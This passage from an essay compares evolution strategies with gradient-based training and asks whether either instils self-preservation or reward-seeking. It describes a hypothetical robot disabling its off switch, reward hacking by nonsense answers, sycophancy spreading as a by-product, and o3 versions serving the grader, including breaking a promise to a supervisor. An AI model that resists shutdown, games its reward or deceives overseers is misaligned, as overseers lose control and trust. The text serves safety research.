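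The reward functions vary, pass on features and compete for survival, so this looks much more like natural selection than ES does. But a reward function survives here by being learnable and distinctive, and an agent that seeks to preserve itself doesn't help its reward function survive. Even a process with real lineages favours self-preservation only if it helps those lineages continue.

### Evolution strategies in the outer loop

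*Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft et al., 2018) also used OpenAI's ES for the outer search, in this case to design a loss function, which is the quantity an agent tries to reduce as it learns. The loss was a small neural network that took in the agent's recent observations and actions and produced a number. The agent used the gradient of that number to update itself.

1. Make 64 noisy copies of the loss function.
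2. Use each copy to train four new agents from scratch by SGD, each in a randomly chosen version of the task, such as hopping with different gravity or body parts.
3. Score each copy by the reward that its agents earn at the end of their training.
4. Use these scores to make an ordinary ES update to the loss function's parameters.

They repeated this 5,000 times. For the first 500 rounds, they mixed in an ordinary policy-gradient loss to get learning started, and gradually removed it.

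In most tasks, the finished loss function could train new agents without access to the reward. It trained them faster than PPO, which used the reward. Its gradients had a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with PPO's, so it was not simply a copy of the usual objective.

The learned loss also encouraged exploration. In one task, an agent had to find out whether hopping forwards or backwards earned reward, so here the loss function did take the reward as an input. Agents trained with PPO often got stuck, while those trained with the learned loss tried both directions and usually settled on the right one.

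In another task, a four-legged agent had to walk to a target. The loss function had evolved only with targets on the right, but it could also train new agents to reach targets on the left. Agents trained with two competing methods, which carried over a trained network instead of a loss function, initially walked the wrong way. When agents trained with the learned loss for much longer than they had during the ES runs, their performance eventually collapsed. The researchers fixed this by changing the outer training so that some agents started from partly trained networks.

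The loss function resembles a drive more than the humanoid's avoidance of falling does. It pushes each new agent towards a kind of outcome without specifying its movements, even in situations that ES never scored. ES still discards all 64 copies of the loss function after every round, so an inner reward system can form without lineages or natural selection among loss functions.

A gradient method could in principle optimize the loss function too, but this is usually impractical. The loss function affects the final score only through the agent's whole lifetime of learning, which here could last tens of thousands of time steps. Backpropagation would have to work backwards through every update to the agent and through the simulated world. Houthooft and colleagues chose ES because it needs only the final score.

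Gradients do work when lifetimes are shorter. Finn and colleagues learned part of a loss function by gradient descent, and Yu and colleagues learned a more elaborate loss. Their method mainly trains agents to imitate demonstrations, and its inner learning is a single SGD step. Other researchers have tuned the reward functions of reinforcement-learning agents by gradient ascent. With small noise and enough copies, ES should also move the loss in nearly the same direction as an exact gradient would.

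The outer loop can even be ordinary policy-gradient training. In RL², a policy gradient trains a network with memory across many tasks, and the network learns to adapt to a new task by changing its memory instead of its weights. RL² adapted far faster than agents using the evolved loss on one of the running tasks, but it was one of the two methods that failed on the targets to the left, so what it learned was less general.

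Houthooft and colleagues point out that RL² doesn't learn to explore because it doesn't directly optimise an agent's final performance, whereas their ES runs scored only final performance. But this is a difference in what the outer loop rewards. A later version of RL², still trained with policy gradients, sets the rewards from early episodes to zero to encourage exploration.

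## Does the training method change what a system ends up pursuing?

In a 2019 Scientific American article, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun trace survival instincts to natural selection. If they are right, we should worry about a training method only to the extent that it works like natural selection, which ES doesn't. Their critics think a capable system could come to protect itself whatever its training method.

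### Where a survival instinct would come from

Zador and LeCun separate intelligence, the ability to use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, from the goal itself. Intelligence evolved in animals because it helped them survive and reproduce, goals that even the simplest organisms have in their nervous systems as instincts. AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". Zador and LeCun think people fear a machine takeover because intelligence and dominance were linked in our often violent primate ancestors.

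Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males sometimes fight. They conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

This is decent evidence that an intelligent animal needn't want to dominate others, but it doesn't show that one could lack a drive to survive, because the animals that don't seek dominance still try to stay alive. The argument also rules out only one source of a survival drive, descent from ancestors that survived.

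A language model could also pick up self-preserving behavior from the text it first learns to predict, because people wrote that text and people evolved. It could reproduce how people talk and act when something threatens them, even if its own training never selected for survival. Researchers who fine-tune a language model with ES start from a model that has already learned from this text.

### Staying switched on to fetch the coffee

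The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system that plans towards almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, unless its designers prevent it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) under the name "instrumental convergence". Survival and resources are instrumental to many final goals, so systems with very different goals may converge on seeking them.

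Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It can disable its off switch first, but doing so reduces its reward by 0.02. Its expected reward is 0.90 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables it. A robot that picks the plan with the higher expected reward will disable the switch, although it gets no reward for survival itself, and the same calculation would apply if it delivered letters instead of coffee.

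The computer scientist Stuart Russell put a coffee example to LeCun in a public online exchange after the article appeared. LeCun answered that designers can add terms to the objective to prevent such behaviour. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.08 for touching the switch would be enough. So the disagreement is partly about whether designers can foresee what to penalise, and partly about whether training gives a system the objective its designers wrote down.

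The robot has to know about the switch, predict what will happen if someone presses it, and choose between plans by their results. The simulated humanoid does none of this and stays upright only because of its bonus. The argument for instrumental convergence applies to systems that can plan, regardless of how they learned to.

That limits how much it can matter whether ES is gradient estimation or natural selection. ES keeps no lineages, so no network trained with it descends from networks that survived by protecting themselves. Zador and LeCun's premise therefore holds for ES as well as for SGD, despite the word "evolution" in the name. But the premise doesn't hold for all AI. The agents that Bejjani and colleagues simulated did reproduce and die, and some learned to seek out resources that nobody had rewarded them for finding.

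Whether ES is natural selection hardly matters for instrumental convergence. If ES and a policy-gradient method each produced a planner with the same goal and knowledge, both planners would have the same reason to disable their off switches. The training method could still matter indirectly, by making such a planner more or less likely or by giving it a different goal.

### Evolution as a warning about training

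In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use evolution to argue that an optimisation process doesn't reliably produce minds that want what the process selects for. They don't claim that AI systems will inherit a survival instinct from their training. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people use contraception. It gave us a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and we now put sucralose in drinks to get the taste without the energy.

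By analogy, an AI system trained to be helpful might end up pursuing something that only coincided with being helpful during training. Zador and LeCun assume that we can choose the goal, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject this assumption. The rest of their argument relies on instrumental convergence, since a capable system with the wrong goal would still have a use for resources and a reason to avoid being switched off.

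In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to earlier versions of the analogy. Pope argued that evolution shaped people's desires only indirectly. It adjusted genomes, which set up the brain's learning rules and rewards, and the brain then learned from experience. AI training adjusts the network that acts, so it is more like learning within a lifetime. On this account, people love ice cream because they ate it and it triggered a reward system that evolved before ice cream existed, so they learned to want more. They are not following an ancestral goal that failed to carry over to the modern world.

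Pope's two levels also appear in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, where an outer search chose the reward and an inner learner learned from it. ES can work at either level. When Qiu and colleagues fine-tune a language model, ES changes the weights of the model that answers the questions, so Pope's objection applies in full. In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, ES adjusted a loss function that then trained new agents, which is much closer to what evolution did. Someone who takes the evolution analogy seriously should therefore worry more about ES in an outer loop than about ES as a replacement for GRPO.

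Pope seems to be right about the structure, but training at a single level can also produce the wrong goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a reinforcement-learning agent earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. This case supports Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion better than sucralose does, because it involves the kind of training that AI developers use. This problem is also easier to fix, because the developers can move the coin.

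Some people in this debate think selective breeding is a better comparison than natural selection. A breeder has a purpose, inspects the animals and can change the criterion if the results are bad. Judging by dogs, this process can produce animals that cooperate with people rather well. In ES, too, a person chooses the criterion and can change it, but the offspring don't reproduce.

Breeding is only partly reassuring, though, because it can produce drives that breeders didn't intend, even while they are watching. Poultry breeders selected meat chickens for fast growth, and because hungrier chickens grow faster, they got birds with such large appetites that farmers have to restrict the breeding stock's feed to keep them healthy. Breeders have also never had to deal with an animal that could work out the breeding criterion.

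### Traits that come along with reward

Lande's equation covers by-products of this kind in animals, because selection on one trait also shifts any other trait that varies together with it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the simpler Price equation for language models. Their population consists of all the pairs of prompt and answer that a model might produce, each with its own probability. Let s measure how strongly a pair shows some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the pair's probability. Then

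change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + a term for changes in the trait scores.

The second term is zero for any trait we can judge from the text alone, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for traits that researchers measure inside the network, since training may change how the network represents them.

For example, suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and flattery appears in 50% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Overall, 32% of the answers are flattering. A training step then raises the share of correct answers to 44% by making each of them 10% more likely. Now 33.2% of the answers are flattering, although the reward depended only on correctness. If flattery had been equally common in correct and wrong answers, the share of flattering answers wouldn't have changed.

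Nothing in the derivation requires a gradient. It holds for any change in the probabilities, as long as the new model never gives an answer that was impossible before. So ES can spread by-products as well, at least in a model that samples its answers. (With greedy decoding, each question has only one possible answer, and the condition fails as soon as an answer changes.)

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which they trained with a GRPO-style method on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model chose correctly. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested a different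 wrong answer. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured changes in sycophancy.

The Price equation is true by definition, so the match is less impressive than it looks. We also need the updated model to calculate ω, so the equation can only describe changes after they happen. We can still use it to audit a training run for traits that nobody meant to reward.

A covariance also can't distinguish a trait that merely accompanies reward from one that helps earn it. When the suggestion is right 90% of the time, following it helps a system get the answer right, just as eating a lot helps a chicken grow. Soubki and colleagues illustrate hitchhiking with the male widowbird's long tail, which they call a sign of fitness, not a cause of it. But in the experiment they cite, males with artificially lengthened tails had more mating success.

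### Why varied training might favour seeking reward

Some traits may spread because they earn reward nearly everywhere. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader (the program or model that assigns the reward) will score highly, and then do that.

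*Physics of RL* presents a toy model with a similar result. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start of training, the more varied the training has to be for it to take over. The boundary between the cases where it takes over and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

As a simplified example, suppose a model can earn reward either through a habit that works in only one environment or through reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards and works in every environment. Training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over the environments. Each update multiplies the odds of any strategy that works in that environment by 1.02. Reward-seeking starts out a million times rarer than any of the habits.

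| Number of environments | Growth in the odds of each habit | Growth in the odds of reward-seeking | Reward-seeking compared with a habit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 million times | 400 million times | A million times rarer |
| 2 | 20,000 times | 400 million times | 50 times rarer |
| 4 | 140 times | 400 million times | About 3 times as common |
| 100 | 1.2 times | 400 million times | About 330 times as common |

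This argument simplifies real training. A strategy that starts out very rare might never appear in the samples, and then no update can reinforce it. Working out what the grader rewards also takes longer than following a habit, and sometimes fails. Still, the argument doesn't depend on backpropagation. A change to the weights that raises the score in a hundred environments affects an offspring's total reward more than one that helps in a single environment, so we should expect ES to favour general strategies too.

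### Measuring whether a model serves its grader

A model that writes honest answers may do so because it is honest or because it thinks the grader rewards honesty, so good behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model is seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed to match.

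They didn't rely on putting the new information in the prompt, because models can be suspicious of what prompts tell them. Instead, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents such as news articles and textbooks. In the documents for one copy, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The documents for the other copy reverse the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

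grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when the users prefer them).

If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap would be 30 percentage points. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap. It matters that the grader's and users' preferences conflict, because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might treat it as the users' taste too.

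The team applied this to several saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow in later versions. The gaps stayed comparatively flat and close to zero when the documents set users against developers, or either against a fictional EU regulation, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief made little difference to the early version. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

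To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards. This version had an average gap of 86 points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, consistent with Redwood's view that it had learned hacking less thoroughly. The team also trained three models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and on short Python tasks they could correctly tell from the measure which authority each model had been trained to please.

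This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can change what a model pursues without a population, mutation or reproduction. The trend comes from a single training run, so we don't know how general it is. The measure also doesn't show why a model follows its grader. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or use approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding further modification. The second would be a case of instrumental convergence.

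### Short answers and nonsense

The most relevant comparison between ES and a gradient method comes from Qiu and colleagues. They trained a 7B Qwen model to give shorter answers, using both ES and GRPO, and looked at how each method went about it. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|,

with length counted in characters. The training set had only two questions, which were what 3 + 5 is and whether penguins can fly if all birds can. The test set had eight, including the capital of France and the number of days in a week. They ran each setting four times, for 1,000 updates each.

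This reward is easy to hack because it depends only on length. For 3 + 5, the answer "8" gets full marks and so does "#". In some GRPO runs, the model learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols. This happened when the penalty for drifting from the original model was zero or very small (a weight β of 0 or 0.01), and a larger penalty prevented it. ES had no such penalty, but Qiu and colleagues saw no hacking in any of its runs.

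The table gives averages on the test questions. The team rescaled the rewards so that 1 is a perfect score and 0 means missing the ideal length by 2,000 characters. Drift is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's. Zero means no change.

| Method | Average reward | Drift | Did any runs hack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
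| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

Qiu and colleagues kept this result in the 2026 revision of their paper, and their ICML poster that year still lists "less tendency to reward hacking" among the advantages of ES. But they left the models that hacked the reward out of the averages, so the first two rows describe only the GRPO runs that didn't hack. A model that answered every test question with one arbitrary character would score about 0.999, well above anything in the table. The ES models' avoidance of hacking therefore can't be explained by honest short answers scoring better.

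The sample is also small, with eight runs across the table's two ES settings. If ES hacked the reward in one run out of five on average, all eight runs would still be clean about 17% of the time.

### Are hacked solutions fragile?

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoothed objective. They argue that a model that hacks its reward usually isn't surrounded by other high-reward models, so its noisy copies would have a low average reward and ES tends not to move toward it.

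This could be true of some hacks, but it is a strange explanation for this one. Smoothing counts against a solution only if noise lowers its reward. Suppose a model answers everything with a single meaningless symbol, and noise makes one of its copies produce a different symbol. The copy earns as much reward as the original. Noise might do more harm to a model that gives correct short answers, for instance by making it verbose again. The hacked solution could easily be more robust to noise, and then smoothing would favour it.

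One direct test would be to add ES-sized noise to the hacked GRPO models and see whether they keep their reward. Another would be to start an ES run from a hacked model. If the hack is fragile, ES should move away from it. Qiu and colleagues also propose a broader theory that noise in the parameters smooths out a jagged reward landscape and so makes training more reliable, but they write that direct evidence for it "still needs to be obtained".

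They also give a second explanation, which seems more plausible here. Because GRPO samples its answers, it can produce a strange one by chance and reinforce it if it scores well. If 1% of a model's sampled answers are short nonsense, a group of 30 will include at least one 26% of the time. ES uses greedy decoding, so a nonsense answer can't be rewarded until the noise makes it some offspring's top choice. If this explanation is right, ES should lose some of its protection when the offspring sample their answers, and that protection would have little to do with optimising a distribution.

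How strongly each method optimized the model may also matter. At lower learning rates, the GRPO models stayed closer to the original model and didn't shorten their answers as much. They reached high rewards only with a high learning rate and a small penalty, the settings where hacking appeared. The ES models reached similar rewards while their behaviour changed less, so training may simply have stopped at a point where their answers still made sense.

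Qiu and colleagues also suggest that models fine-tuned with ES are less likely to lose the original model's ethical guardrails. Two training questions are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Abdi and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, because they found that ES made models forget abilities the training task didn't test, and guardrails are also untested. Parameter noise doesn't always prevent reward hacking either, since an evolution strategy produced the Q*bert network that scored points by repeatedly jumping to its death.

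### Comparing drives directly

The conciseness experiment measured nonsense answers, and Højmark and colleagues measured deference to a grader at different stages of gradient-based training. Neither experiment compared self-preservation or resource-seeking under ES and gradient training, so any claim that ES makes these drives more or less likely is still a guess.

An experiment to test this wouldn't be especially hard to design. Researchers could train copies of one pretrained model with ES and with GRPO on tasks where an agent does better if it avoids a shutdown or stockpiles resources, without rewarding either directly. They would stop both methods at the same average reward, so that neither copy was better trained than the other. Then they would test the copies on new tasks where avoiding a shutdown has no benefit. If an agent still avoided it, the behavior would be closer to a drive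 than to a useful tactic. A third copy, trained with ES on shuffled rewards, would show how much of any change came from random drift.

If self-preservation comes from planning towards goals, the ES and GRPO copies should show similar amounts of it once they plan equally well. If the smoothed objective matters, the difference between them should grow with σ, and which copies show more would depend on whether self-protective behaviour survives noise in the weights better than the alternatives do. Running the grader-gap test on the same copies would also show whether ES teaches a model to serve its grader as readily as ordinary reinforcement learning seems to.
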